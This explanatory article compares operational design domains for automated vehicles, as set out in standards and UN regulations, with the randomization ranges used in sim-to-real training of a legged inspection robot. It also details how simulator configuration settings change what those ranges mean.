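# Operational design domains and the randomization ranges used in sim-to-real training

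## What are an operational design domain and a randomization range?

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which developers design an automated system, such as certain roads in certain weather at certain hours. The term comes from the field of self-driving vehicles, and companies use it to tell regulators and the public where a vehicle can drive itself. The term "randomization range" comes from robotics. Engineers who train a robot's control software in simulation often set quantities such as the friction of the floor and the weight of the load at random. A randomization range is the interval from which the simulator draws the value of one of these quantities.

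The two look alike because each is a list of conditions with limits. This raises the question of whether the ranges could serve as an ODD, which would make the settings of a training run an explicit, checkable account of where the robot may work. Few published works address this question directly. The closest come from aviation and research on safety assurance, and much of the answer is inferred from two separate literatures.

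### The operational design domain

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), or J3016, published by SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace and vehicle industries. J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, from none to full. It defines an ODD as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or a feature of one, "is specifically designed to function". These conditions can include limits on environment, place and time of day, as well as road or traffic features that must be present or absent.

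One of the standard's examples is a driverless vehicle designed to run only inside a mapped military base, in daylight, and at no more than 25 mph. Another is a truck that takes parts from a sea port to a distribution center 30 miles away. Its ODD is daytime operation inside that port and on the specific roads of the route. The first example includes different kinds of limits, because the vehicle controls its own speed but can only detect whether it is daylight.

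An ODD belongs to a system or feature, not to the whole vehicle, so one car can have a freeway feature and a parking feature with different ODDs. The definition covers the conditions a system is designed for and doesn't require that anyone has tested the system in them. J3016 is a vocabulary and imposes no requirements on driving systems, so the duties that come with declaring an ODD have other sources.

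The wording of the definition has been stable. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, repeats it but moves the list of restrictions to a note. FAME's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025), from an EU-funded taxonomy, gives it as the current consensus. These definitions are all for road vehicles, however. J3016 covers motor vehicles on roads open to the public, so the term applies to a walking robot in a factory only by extension.

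### A walking robot and its simulator

One example is a four-legged robot that inspects a factory floor. It carries a camera and a few other instruments, and several times a day it walks a fixed route between the machines and photographs gauges. The floor is mostly dry concrete, with some oil near the presses. The robot is imaginary but ordinary. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) describes inspection and monitoring as the main business case for four-legged robots. It reports deployments on offshore oil and gas facilities, in mines and at nuclear sites, and shows one model at work in a manufacturing plant.

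The robot's policy, the trained function that maps its observations to its actions, keeps it on its feet. In the typical design that Frey and colleagues describe, a walking controller runs some 50 to 200 times a second. It takes in the positions and speeds of the joints, the torques on them, readings from motion sensors in the body and sometimes a picture of the terrain ahead. It outputs a target position for each joint, and faster controllers in the motors turn those targets into torque. The policy is a small neural network by current standards, with fewer than ten million adjustable numbers.

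Engineers train the walking policy with reinforcement learning instead of writing its rules by hand. A training program runs the policy, scores the result with a numeric reward (higher, for instance, when the robot moves at the speed it was told to), and adjusts the network to increase the total reward. Early in training the robot falls constantly. Training on hardware would be slow and expensive, so engineers use a simulator, a program that uses a physical model to compute the robot's next state. Modern simulators can run thousands of copies of the robot at once.

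Somebody has to choose values for the physical model's simulator parameters, such as the mass of each part of the leg, the friction between foot and floor, and the delay between a command and the motor's response. Some are hard to measure, and some change as the robot wears. Errors also come from the model itself. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists many of these. For example, the simulator treats feet and floors as rigid when real ones deform, and simulators rarely model the drop in a battery's voltage under load.

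A policy that walks well in simulation may therefore walk badly in the factory. For example, simulators often underestimate friction, and the resulting motor commands can be too weak to get the real robot moving (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021, *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*). A policy may even depend on an error in the simulator, because training rewards whatever works in simulation.

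Aljalbout and colleagues separate two things that people often run together. The "reality gap" is the difference between the simulated environment and the real one. The "performance gap" is the difference in how well a given policy $\pi$ does in each:

$$G_{\text{perf}} = \left| J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \right|$$

Here $J$ is the expected return, the total reward that the policy collects in an average run, with later rewards counting somewhat less. Researchers use "sim-to-real gap" loosely, but its most useful meaning is this performance gap, which can be small even where the simulator is wrong, provided the policy is robust to the error. Theorists sometimes use the term for a different quantity. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) defines it as how far the trained policy falls short of the best possible policy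 when both run in the real world.

### Domain randomization

Domain randomization is a way to get that robustness. Engineers who don't know the friction of the factory floor can train the policy on many simulated floors with different friction and hope that it works on the real one. Muratore and colleagues trace the idea, which predates its name, to the 1990s, when Nick Jakobi and others added random noise to simulated sensors and motors and moved the resulting controllers to real robots.

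Formally, let $\xi$ be a vector with one entry for each simulator parameter that varies, and let $p(\xi)$ be a probability distribution that the developers choose. Training proceeds in episodes, each a simulated run from a fresh start. At the start of an episode the simulator draws a $\xi$ from $p$ and builds a world with those values, and the policy acts in it. If $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy's network, training looks for the $\theta$ that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

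$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[ \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t} r_t \;\middle|\; \theta, \xi \right] \right]$$

The inner expectation is the usual reinforcement learning objective in one world. It averages over possible runs $\tau$ of $T$ steps. The reward at step $t$ is $r_t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, shrinks later rewards. Domain randomization adds only the outer expectation, which averages over worlds.

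Most commonly, each parameter has its own randomization range. *Active Domain Randomization* (2019) defines this range as a closed interval $[\xi_{\text{low}}, \xi_{\text{high}}]$ from which the simulator draws uniformly, so every value is equally likely. Suppose the inspection robot's engineers vary the friction coefficient (lower means a more slippery floor) from 0.4 to 1.0 and the payload from 0 to 5 kg. One episode might have a friction coefficient of 0.83 and a payload of 1.2 kg, and the next 0.47 and 4.6 kg. Together, the two ranges form a rectangle of possible worlds. With more parameters, the rectangle becomes a box with one dimension per parameter.

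Randomization ranges can cover many parameters. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), where the robot's task involves a puck on a table, varies 95 parameters, including the mass of every link in the robot's body, the damping of every joint and the height of the table. The parameters can also be visual. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017), which is about locating objects in camera images, varies textures, lights, clutter and the position of the camera.

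Drawing randomized values once per episode is a convention, and some values are redrawn more often. In the puck experiment, the mass and damping stay fixed for the whole episode, but the sensor noise and the time between actions change at every step. Muratore and colleagues remark that drawing once per episode has no rigorous theoretical justification, though there are practical reasons for it. If the sizes of blocks in a stack changed at every step, the blocks would keep overlapping or losing contact, and they would move without a physical cause. A complete randomization configuration therefore records when the simulator redraws each value, as well as the ranges and distributions.

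Because the training objective is an average, the randomization ranges may not be reliable limits of use. If the inspection robot's policy fell over whenever friction was below 0.45, it would fail in one twelfth of all draws, but training could still settle on it if it did better than the alternatives everywhere else. According to *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a wider distribution covers larger errors in the model but makes learning harder and may make the policy more conservative. For a walking robot, that could mean a slow, stiff gait on good floors. Engineers may therefore narrow a range to help training, regardless of which floors they expect the robot to meet.

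### Is the real world inside the ranges?

Nothing in the objective refers to the real factory. The link is an assumption, which Leibovich, Jacob and colleagues (2021), in *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real*, write down as the hypothesis underlying domain randomization. If $\xi_{\text{real}}$ stands for the parameters of the real world, then

$$p(\xi_{\text{real}}) > 0$$

The hypothesis is that the real world lies in the support of the distribution, which is the set of parameter values the distribution can produce. This set is the policy's trained region. The formula has to change for continuous parameters, because any single value then has probability zero. Leibovich and colleagues instead require the distribution to give positive probability to some area around $\xi_{\text{real}}$ within which no policy's performance changes much. With uniform ranges, the hypothesis is simply that each real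 value lies inside its interval. It remains the standard account of the method. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), for example, describes domain randomization as training broadly enough for the real world to fall within the training support.

The hypothesis assumes that $\xi_{\text{real}}$ exists, meaning that the simulator would behave like the real factory if it were given the right parameter values. Fickinger and colleagues make this an explicit premise of their theory, in which the real environment is one member of the family of simulators and the learner never observes its true parameter values. Real simulators satisfy this premise only roughly. For example, the inspection robot's battery sags late in its round. If the simulator doesn't model the battery, no value of friction or payload corresponds to that condition, so widening their ranges won't cover it. Randomizing motor strength might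 approximate it. This is one reason engineers usually begin by making the simulator resemble the real system. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) explains that this work comes before any randomization and is meant to ensure that the randomized simulators cover the variability of the real world.

It also treats the real world as a single point, which is reasonable for a laboratory test with one robot on one surface. In a factory, conditions change, as when someone mounts a heavier instrument, a press leaks, or the rubber on the robot's feet wears smooth. Some of these conditions may lie inside the box and others outside it, so the hypothesis can stop holding within a day. Even when it holds, it establishes only that training could have produced such conditions, not how well the policy walks in them.

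### A claim and an instruction

An ODD for the inspection robot might limit it to concrete floors in one hall, dry or slightly damp, with a payload of at most 4 kg. Its randomization configuration has friction from 0.4 to 1.0 and a payload from 0 to 5 kg. Both set limits on conditions, but a developer writes an ODD for other people. AVSC's *Best Practice for Describing an Operational Design Domain*, from an industry consortium for automated-vehicle safety, offers manufacturers a framework for communicating with public agencies and the general public. An ODD is therefore a claim that can be true or false, and others can hold the developer to it. A randomization range is an instruction to the sampler, the code that draws the numbers. In the original form of the method, as Fickinger and colleagues describe it, engineers chose broad uniform ranges that looked reasonable. The sampler can correctly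 draw friction values between 0.4 and 1.0 even if every floor in the factory has a friction of 0.3.

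## What does declaring an operational design domain commit a developer to?

The standards and regulations for automated vehicles give a developer who declares an ODD six duties, though no single document contains them all. The developer has to state the operating conditions, justify them, and test the system across them. The system has to detect when conditions leave the declared limits, which is called an ODD exit, and respond safely. The developer also has to control changes, because new software or a new sensor can make the declared limits wrong.

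These documents differ in legal force. Companies adopt standards from ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and UL (a US safety-standards organization) voluntarily, while UN vehicle regulations bind manufacturers in the countries that apply them. Developers of a factory robot could borrow from both kinds of document but would rarely have to follow either.

### Who responds at the boundary

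J3016's levels of driving automation determine who has to respond to an ODD exit. At levels 1 and 2, a human driver supervises throughout and takes over whenever necessary. At level 3, the system does all the driving inside its ODD, but a person must be ready to take over. According to SAE International, the system determines that it is about to exceed its limits, alerts that person, and keeps driving for at least several seconds while they respond. At level 4, the system may prompt a passenger to drive, but if nobody does, it has to bring the vehicle to a safe stop itself. Level 5 systems aren't limited to an ODD.

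By definition, Level 3 and 4 features also monitor their ODD limits while they run and prevent anyone from engaging them outside those limits. A feature that can't detect whether it is inside its ODD therefore fits neither level. But the manufacturer assigns the level as a statement of design intent, and SAE International acknowledges that no complete set of tests could verify it.

It can also be hard to tell exactly when a vehicle has left its ODD. J3016 gives the example of a level 3 highway feature whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade briefly, the feature keeps going by using a digital map or following the car in front. Later the lines fade for longer, and it prompts the person to take over. The system determines when a change in conditions is serious enough to require a handover. The limit written in the ODD ("clearly visible lane lines") therefore differs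 from the one that triggers a handover, which the ODD doesn't state.

A level 4 system's response ends in a minimal risk condition, which J3016 defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. Depending on the vehicle, the fault and the surroundings, this might mean stopping in the lane, pulling onto the shoulder or driving back to the depot. In one example, a driverless car in a city center has a system failure, turns on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and calls for help. If the driving computer has failed, the vehicle may still have a simpler backup that stops it wherever it is. J3016 calls this a failure mitigation strategy and doesn't count it as reaching a minimal risk condition.

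For the inspection robot, developers would have to work out what "stable" means. A parked car stays put with its motor off, but a four-legged robot has to keep balancing to stand. Its minimal risk condition might be lying on the floor with its motors off. On an oily patch, it would have to lower itself on slipping feet, and in a busy aisle it could end up in the path of a forklift. The developers would need to design and test this maneuver separately, since a policy that walks well may never have been trained to lie down.

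### Stating the conditions

SAE International lists the April 2021 edition of J3016 as current, although ISO has marked their jointly published version for revision. J3016 gives little detail about the attributes an ODD should cover. BSI addressed this in 2020 with PAS 1883, a taxonomy of operating conditions for automated driving. It was the forerunner of an international standard, ISO 34503 (2023), which specifies a taxonomy and a way to write an ODD with it.

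Both documents divide conditions into three broad categories. Scenery covers the fixed surroundings, environmental conditions cover weather and similar factors, and dynamic elements cover traffic and the vehicle's own motion. The table gives some attributes from each category, with statements the developer of an imaginary campus shuttle might write.

| Category | Sample attributes | Statements for a campus shuttle |
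|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Road type, slope, lane markings, surface condition, junctions, tunnels | Include campus roads with slopes up to 6%. Exclude icy or flooded surfaces. |
| Environmental conditions | Wind, rain, snow, fog, lighting, connectivity | Include daylight and rain up to 2 mm per hour. Exclude snowfall. |
| Dynamic elements | Types and density of other traffic, the vehicle's own speed | Include pedestrians and cyclists. Include speeds up to 25 km/h. |

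Under ISO 34503, a developer can include an attribute, exclude it, or make it conditional on another. For example, the shuttle's developer could exclude speeds above 15 km/h from the ODD when the road is wet. Conditional statements matter because the effects of conditions often combine. Separate limits on speed and wetness would either permit the dangerous combination or rule out safe ones.

The developer also has to choose how the ODD treats conditions it doesn't mention. A permissive ODD allows anything the developer hasn't excluded, while a restrictive ODD forbids anything the developer hasn't included. Suppose the inspection robot's ODD mentions concrete, dampness and payload but not slopes. The robot may climb a loading ramp if the ODD is permissive, but not if it is restrictive. Restrictive ODDs are safer when developers have forgotten something, but they are longer because developers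 have to name every ordinary condition they want to allow.

These taxonomies describe conditions largely in terms that people on site can recognize or measure. For example, they may describe a road surface as wet, icy or contaminated, whereas a simulator needs a friction coefficient. The taxonomies leave most of the other duties to other documents, so a developer can use ISO 34503 to write a precise, well-organized ODD even if the vehicle fails in half of the conditions it covers.

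### Justifying the conditions

Developers usually justify an ODD with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The definition in ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025) limits the claim to one feature "in a given environment". If the environment changes, the argument no longer supports the claim.

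UL 4600, UL's standard for evaluating autonomous products, sets out what such a safety case has to cover. UL published it in 2020 and issued a third edition in March 2023. The developer argues that the vehicle is safe, and an independent assessor checks whether the argument covers the required topics and whether the evidence supports it. The standard doesn't prescribe a particular design or a test that every vehicle must pass.

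In the safety case, the developer has to define the ODD, argue that the definition covers the relevant features of the real environment, and show that risk stays acceptable within the ODD. The safety case also has to address exits from the ODD, including those caused by changes in the vehicle's surroundings. For example, a new floor coating could take the inspection robot outside its ODD overnight.

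Much of UL 4600 consists of prompts, which are lists of things for the developer to consider, each with one of four strengths. The safety case must address every mandatory prompt and every required prompt that applies to the product. Developers can set aside a highly recommended prompt if they give a reason, and recommended prompts are optional. A list for the inspection robot might include liquids on the floor, loose cables, slopes and people who walk too close. The developers might answer that the hall has no slopes and support this with a floor survey. An assessor could then check the survey, but would have nothing to check if the ODD simply omitted slopes.

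Prompt lists work best for catching omissions that someone has made before. They can't contain a hazard that nobody has thought of, and a careless developer can answer every prompt in a sentence, so much depends on the assessor. The public can't do the assessor's job, because UL 4600 doesn't require a developer to publish its safety case, even if it announces where its vehicle operates.

### A limit with legal force

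*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) is an example of these duties in law. It covers automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself on a motorway while the person in the driver's seat remains available to take over. According to United Nations treaty records, the original version entered into force on 22 January 2021 and limited the system to 60 km/h. In practice, that confined it mostly to traffic jams.

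The UN's vehicle regulation forum, WP.29, voted in June 2022 to raise the maximum speed to 130 km/h, according to *UN R157* (2022), an entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. The change took effect in January 2023. A manufacturer may declare a speed above 60 km/h only if the system can change lanes during an emergency stop procedure, for instance to reach the hard shoulder. The system's forward detection range must also be at least 46 meters for 60 km/h, 90 meters for 100 km/h and 150 meters for 130 km/h.

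The detection distances follow from how long a car takes to stop. The United Nations regulation bases the values above 60 km/h on a deceleration of 5 m/s². From speed $v$, a car that brakes with constant deceleration $a$ travels

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

before it stops. At 130 km/h, or 36.1 m/s, this comes to about 130 meters. The required 150 meters therefore leaves some 20 meters, or just over half a second of travel, for the system to react.

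The same formula shows why a fixed speed limit isn't enough. If a slippery road halves the available deceleration, a car with a 150-meter view can stop in time only at speeds up to about 99 km/h, even if it reacts instantly. The regulation therefore requires the system to lower its maximum speed to suit its actual detection range and braking ability. The manufacturer has to show a technical service, the body that conducts the approval tests, how the system does this. The permitted speed depends on friction and visibility, and a list of independent ranges, like the box of friction and payload values in the earlier example, couldn't express that dependence.

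The driver can activate the system only if all of the following conditions are met. The road must prohibit pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing directions of traffic. Environmental conditions must allow operation, the system must have passed its self-check, and the driver must be belted and available. As part of the self-check, the system must detect at least one object at or beyond the manufacturer's declared detection range after the car starts. If any activation condition is no longer met, the system must normally issue an immediate request for the driver to take over.

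For a planned event, meaning one known in advance, such as the end of a motorway, the system must request that the driver take over early enough for the car to stop before it gets there, even if the driver never responds. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or sudden bad weather, the system must make the request as soon as it detects the event. The warning has to escalate within 4 seconds. If the driver still hasn't responded, the system begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. It turns on the hazard lights and stops the car, usually decelerating at no more than 4 m/s². The driver then can't reactivate the system until the next engine start.

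If a car holds 130 km/h for the full 10 seconds, it covers 361 meters, and braking at 4 m/s² takes another 163. The total distance between the request and the stop is more than half a kilometer, or less if the car slows down earlier. In sudden fog, much of that distance could lie outside the ODD. J3016 allows a system to operate temporarily outside its ODD while it responds to an exit. The United Nations regulation has a separate term, "boundary of functional operation", for the wider limits within which the system can still drive, hand over and stop.

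This suggests that a robot's declared envelope should be smaller than the set of conditions its policy can handle. If the inspection robot starts to slip at a friction coefficient of 0.4, a declared limit of 0.4 leaves it no margin to detect the problem and lie down. The margin it needs depends on how quickly conditions change and how long the response takes.

### Approval and changes

To get approval under Regulation No. 157, a manufacturer must state the ODD limits, list the variables the system senses along with their working ranges, and explain what happens when the system reaches a limit. It must also show that the system won't increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The approval authority checks these claims by reviewing documents, making spot checks, and running tests on tracks and public roads. It doesn't test every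 condition in the ODD, and the manufacturer remains responsible for safety after approval.

Here too, officials can see some evidence that car buyers cannot. The authority receives a formal documentation package and must keep it available for at least 10 years after production ends. The manufacturer keeps its more sensitive safety analysis but must open it to inspection. This arrangement could suit robotics companies that regard their training settings as trade secrets.

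Under the United Nations regulation, manufacturers must report every modification of an approved vehicle type. The authority may accept revised documents, require further tests or decide that the vehicle needs a new approval. Even a change in how a sensor is mounted requires notification and further assessment. Each car also records when the system asks the driver to take over, whether the event was planned, and which software version was running. Investigators can use these records to see how often each version encountered conditions it couldn't handle.

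Retraining a robot's policy does not automatically trigger a comparable review. The inspection robot's engineers could narrow the friction range, train a new network and install it on the robot the same day. Under rules like those of Regulation No. 157, they would first have to tell someone outside the team about the change, who would decide whether the old evidence still applied.

### The rules of 2025 and 2026

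Regulation No. 157 covers one feature on one kind of road. Newer rules are broader and contain fewer fixed numbers. ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, gives guidance on designing, testing and operating level 3 and 4 systems and describes how to build a safety case for them. It replaced a 2020 technical report and added material on the safety of AI. It does not apply to systems that were already in use or under development when it was published. ISO marked it for revision in December 2025, eight months after publication.

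On 24 June 2026, WP.29 adopted what Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. Its core is a set of common safety requirements and a shared validation method, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists two texts, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, and says the latter covers cars, buses, trucks and some light vehicles. Countries participating in Regulation No. 185 recognize one another's approvals, while the technical regulation is for countries to write into their own law, as the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains.

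When the new draft rules came before WP.29 in March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the working group explained that they relied more on the developer's safety case, safety management system and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs. AUTOCRYPT summarizes the standard as requiring a system to be at least as safe as a competent human driver within its ODD. The choice of ODD therefore affects how hard the standard is to meet, since a system that drives only in dry daylight has to match a human driver only in those conditions.

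Regulation No. 157 is dated 24 June 2020 and entered into force the following January, so a similar timetable would bring the newly adopted Regulation No. 185 into force in early 2027. Officials were also still working out how to apply the new rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes draft guidance on what evidence manufacturers should supply, with a restructured version due in September 2026. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes the rules but treats them as the start of a regulatory framework, not as a final validation of the technology.

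### Convenient and incomplete ODDs

One objection to ODDs is that developers can define them to suit themselves. SAE International acknowledges in a footnote to J3016 that an ODD may reflect business considerations, such as potential revenue and the manufacturer's strategy for managing risk. Developers can also leave out conditions their system handles badly. After an accident in those conditions, they might point out that the system was never meant to handle them.

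A narrow ODD is still often the right engineering choice. Airport shuttles, for example, have run without drivers for decades because their tracks are enclosed and their routes are fixed. Excluding a condition also means that the system has to detect it. If the inspection robot's developers exclude oily floors, the robot needs some way to recognize oil before it slips, or the factory needs a reliable way to keep the robot off it. For a level 3 or 4 feature, "it was outside the ODD" is a weak defense, since the feature was supposed to detect the exit and respond.

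That reply depends on someone holding the developer to the duty. J3016 doesn't do this, but Regulation No. 157 does. The regulation also sets boundaries within which manufacturers must define their ODD, so they can't, for instance, declare city streets with cyclists. A robotics company that publishes an ODD voluntarily faces neither constraint, so readers would have to ask both where the limits are and what the robot does at each one.

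Another objection is that no ODD can be complete. J3016's definition introduces its list of restrictions with "including, but not limited to", and the real world always has conditions that the list doesn't mention. Some entries are also vague. J3016's examples include "fair weather conditions", and two engineers could disagree about whether light drizzle counts as fair weather.

Measured quantities such as millimeters of rain per hour reduce vagueness, and taxonomies and prompt lists make omissions less likely. For collision risks that its specific rules don't cover, Regulation No. 157 requires the system to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could. A similar clause for the inspection robot would need a different benchmark, because there is no agreed standard for how well a four-legged robot should handle unexpected conditions such as a puddle.

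## What does a randomization configuration actually say?

A randomization configuration is more precise than an ODD phrase like "fair weather conditions", because it consists of numbers and settings that a program carries out exactly. But a range such as "friction, 0.3 to 1.2" isn't enough to determine how slippery the simulated floors were. That also depends on the rest of the entry, how the simulator handles contact between two surfaces, and sometimes how well training went.

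Engineers write these configurations in the format of their training framework, such as NVIDIA's Isaac Lab, Genesis World, or mjlab, which runs on the MuJoCo physics engine. The formats differ, but their entries have much the same parts.

### The parts of an entry

In mjlab's *Domain Randomization*, an entry has five main parts:

- The field is the simulator quantity to change, such as the friction of the feet.
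- The range is a pair of numbers.
- The distribution determines how the program draws a value from that pair.
- The operation determines whether the program sets the field to the drawn value, multiplies the original value by it, or adds it to the original.
- The mode determines when the program draws again.

The distribution can change what the two numbers mean. With the default uniform distribution, 0.3 and 1.2 are limits, and half of the draws fall below 0.75. A log-uniform distribution, which suits quantities that span several orders of magnitude, keeps the same limits but makes smaller values more likely, so half of the draws fall below 0.6. With a Gaussian distribution, mjlab uses the first number as the mean and the second as the standard deviation. The pair 0.3 and 1.2 would then set no limits, and about 40% of the draws would be negative, which is impossible for friction. NVIDIA's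 *Domain Randomization for RL*, an older tutorial, uses the second number as the variance instead, so a pair of 1.0 and 0.04 gives a standard deviation of 0.2 there and 0.04 in mjlab.

The operation matters just as much. Suppose the robot's model file gives its feet a friction of 0.6. With a range of 0.3 to 1.2, setting the value produces 0.3 to 1.2, scaling produces 0.18 to 0.72, and adding produces 0.9 to 1.8. To work out the last two, a reader needs the model file as well as the configuration. The convention can also change from one line to the next. In Genesis World's *Domain randomization*, the function for friction takes a ratio, while the one for mass takes the mass itself in kilograms.

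Scaling and adding normally start from the original value every time, so doubling the friction three times in mjlab gives twice the original, not eight times. But engineers can define their own operations, and one of mjlab's examples adds a random amount within ±0.01 to the current friction every 0.5 to 1 second. That range limits each step but not the friction itself, which would typically have moved by about 0.4 after an hour of simulated time unless another entry had reset it.

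The mode can be "startup" (at the beginning of the run), "reset" (at the start of each episode) or "interval" (at regular times). mjlab's *Changelog* lists another mode, added in March 2026, that fires at every step. With "startup", each simulated copy of the robot keeps its value for the whole run. Genesis World's example uses only eight copies. On average, the lowest and highest of eight uniform draws span 78% of the range, so the policy could easily train without encountering conditions near either limit. Runs with thousands of copies largely avoid this problem for a single parameter, but they still include only some of the possible combinations of parameter values.

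Isaac Lab has a similar restriction on friction. According to *isaaclab.envs.mdp*, a scene in its PhysX physics engine can hold at most 64,000 surface materials. The framework therefore draws a fixed number of materials once and assigns them to the robots at random. If an engineer asks for 50 materials, the policy trains on at most 50 friction values, however wide the range is.

Engineers often choose the mode for speed. When a robot's mass changes, mjlab must recalculate other quantities in every simulated world, so it recommends changing mass only at startup or reset. Isaac Lab recommends changing it only during initialization. In the factory, though, the robot's mass might change between two rounds because someone mounts a heavier instrument.

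### A configuration for the inspection robot

So far, the inspection robot has had simplified ranges for friction and payload. The table replaces them with three example entries from mjlab.

| Entry | Range | Operation and mode | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot friction | 0.3 to 1.2 (no unit) | Set, at each reset | Gives the feet a friction coefficient between 0.3 and 1.2 |
| Joint offset | −0.01 to 0.01 radians | Add, at startup | Shifts each joint's reference position by up to 0.57 degrees |
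| Torso center of mass | −0.02 to 0.02 meters on each horizontal axis | Add, at startup | Moves the torso's balance point by up to 2 cm on each axis |

All three examples use the uniform distribution, which they don't specify because it is the default. The joint example also omits its unit, but MuJoCo stores the positions of rotating joints in radians.

The friction entry covers only sliding friction, the only kind that matters for mjlab's standard contacts. The joint entry simulates calibration errors, where the joint angles the robot measures for a straight leg are slightly wrong. The third entry moves the center of mass forward, backward or sideways, but never up or down. Because the two horizontal draws are independent, the total shift can reach 2.8 cm diagonally. None of the three entries covers a raised center of mass, which a camera on a tall mast would cause.

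The ODD imagined earlier for this robot allowed a payload of up to 4 kg, but the new configuration has no payload entry. The center-of-mass entry covers part of a payload's effect. If the torso weighs 10 kg, a 2 kg instrument mounted 12 cm in front of the torso's center of mass moves the combined center forward by 2 cm. That shift is just inside the range, but the policy has never trained with the extra 2 kg.

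### Settings outside the list

Some of the most important ODD conditions are also missing from these entries. The robot's walking speed depends on the commands it receives in training, and slopes depend on the terrain. mjlab handles terrain shape in a separate system. In Genesis World's walking example, the code that resets an episode draws new speed commands. Isaac Lab groups commands, observations and events separately, and treats pushes as events with their own functions.

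The friction range could be misleading without the terrain settings. A robot standing still on a ramp needs a friction coefficient of at least $\tan\theta$, where $\theta$ is the slope angle. With a coefficient of 0.3, it slides on any ramp steeper than about 17 degrees, however good its policy is. If the simulated terrain was flat, the lower limit of 0.3 applies only to flat floors.

Delay can also be set elsewhere in the code. Since April 2026, mjlab users have set the delay between command and response in each motor's description. The *Domain Randomization Tuning Guide* for LeggedGym-Ex, a toolkit for training legged robots, instead puts delay in the same block as friction, mass and pushes. It recommends a range of 0 to 3 steps. The guide's text defines these as control steps of 20 milliseconds, for a maximum delay of 60 milliseconds, but a comment in its code describes them as simulation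 steps. If the simulator takes four steps per control step, the maximum would be only 15 milliseconds.

### Friction depends on both surfaces

A measured friction coefficient describes a pair of materials, such as rubber on dry concrete. Simulators usually store one value for each object and combine the two values when the objects touch. The range of 0.3 to 1.2 applies only to the robot's feet, so the simulated friction between the feet and the floor also depends on the floor's value and the rule for combining the two. The table is based on an assumed floor value of 0.5.

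| Combination rule | Contact friction when foot friction is 0.3 | Contact friction when foot friction is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Maximum | 0.50 | 1.20 |

Engineers using the PhysX engine in version 2 of Isaac Lab can choose any of these rules. The default is the average, as Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.sim.spawners.materials.physics_materials_cfg* shows.

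MuJoCo instead gives each object a priority number. When two objects touch, it uses the friction of the one with the higher priority, or the larger friction value if the priorities are equal. mjlab therefore recommends giving the feet a higher priority than the floor. Contact friction then ranges from 0.3 to 1.2 on any floor. If the floor had the higher priority, contact friction would always be the floor's 0.5, and the randomization would have no effect.

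Forgetting the priority setting can remove slippery conditions from training. With equal priorities and a floor friction of 1.0, any foot friction below 1.0 gives a contact friction of exactly 1.0. This happens in 78% of draws, and the policy never trains on a more slippery contact, even though the configuration has a lower limit of 0.3.

Averaging can also make some floors impossible to reproduce by varying only the friction of the feet. With a floor value of 0.5, even a frictionless foot gives a contact friction of 0.25. LeggedGym-Ex estimates the friction of polished floors at about 0.2, so reproducing one would require lowering the floor's value.

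The same friction values can produce different contact friction in different physics engines. Isaac Lab 3.0 can run a robot on PhysX or Newton. Both engines use the same friction values, but the combination modes in Isaac Lab's new material settings apply only to PhysX. Newton's *MuJoCo Integration* describes how Newton passes its settings, including any priorities, to MuJoCo. If a team switched from PhysX's average to MuJoCo's maximum without editing a number, the contact friction range would change from 0.4–0.85 to 0.5–1.2.

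Engineers can avoid the problem by randomizing the friction of a foot-and-floor pair directly, which mjlab also supports. A range of 0.4 to 1.0 then means contact friction of 0.4 to 1.0. They still have to decide whether all four feet share one value, as on an evenly damp floor, or each get a separately drawn value, as on a floor with patches of oil. MuJoCo also stores a pair's friction separately for the two directions along the floor, so engineers have to set both to the same value, or the program may randomize only one.

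Mass has similar complications. A heavier object is usually also harder to rotate, but neither mjlab's basic mass function nor Genesis World's changes the resistance to rotation. Isaac Lab recalculates it by default, on the assumption that the object has uniform density. For uncertainty about a robot's own mass, mjlab recommends a function that changes both together, with a parameter $\alpha$:

$$\frac{m_{\text{new}}}{m_{\text{original}}} = e^{2\alpha}$$

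In mjlab's example, $\alpha$ ranges from −0.1 to 0.1. A comment beside it gives the variation as ±10%, but the formula works out to −18% to +22%. A reviewer who relied on the comment would underestimate the range by about half.

Some combinations of values inside the ranges can't occur in reality. Isaac Lab samples static friction, which resists the start of sliding, separately from dynamic friction, which acts during sliding. By default, dynamic friction can exceed static friction, which violates a physical constraint noted in Isaac Lab. An optional setting prevents this.

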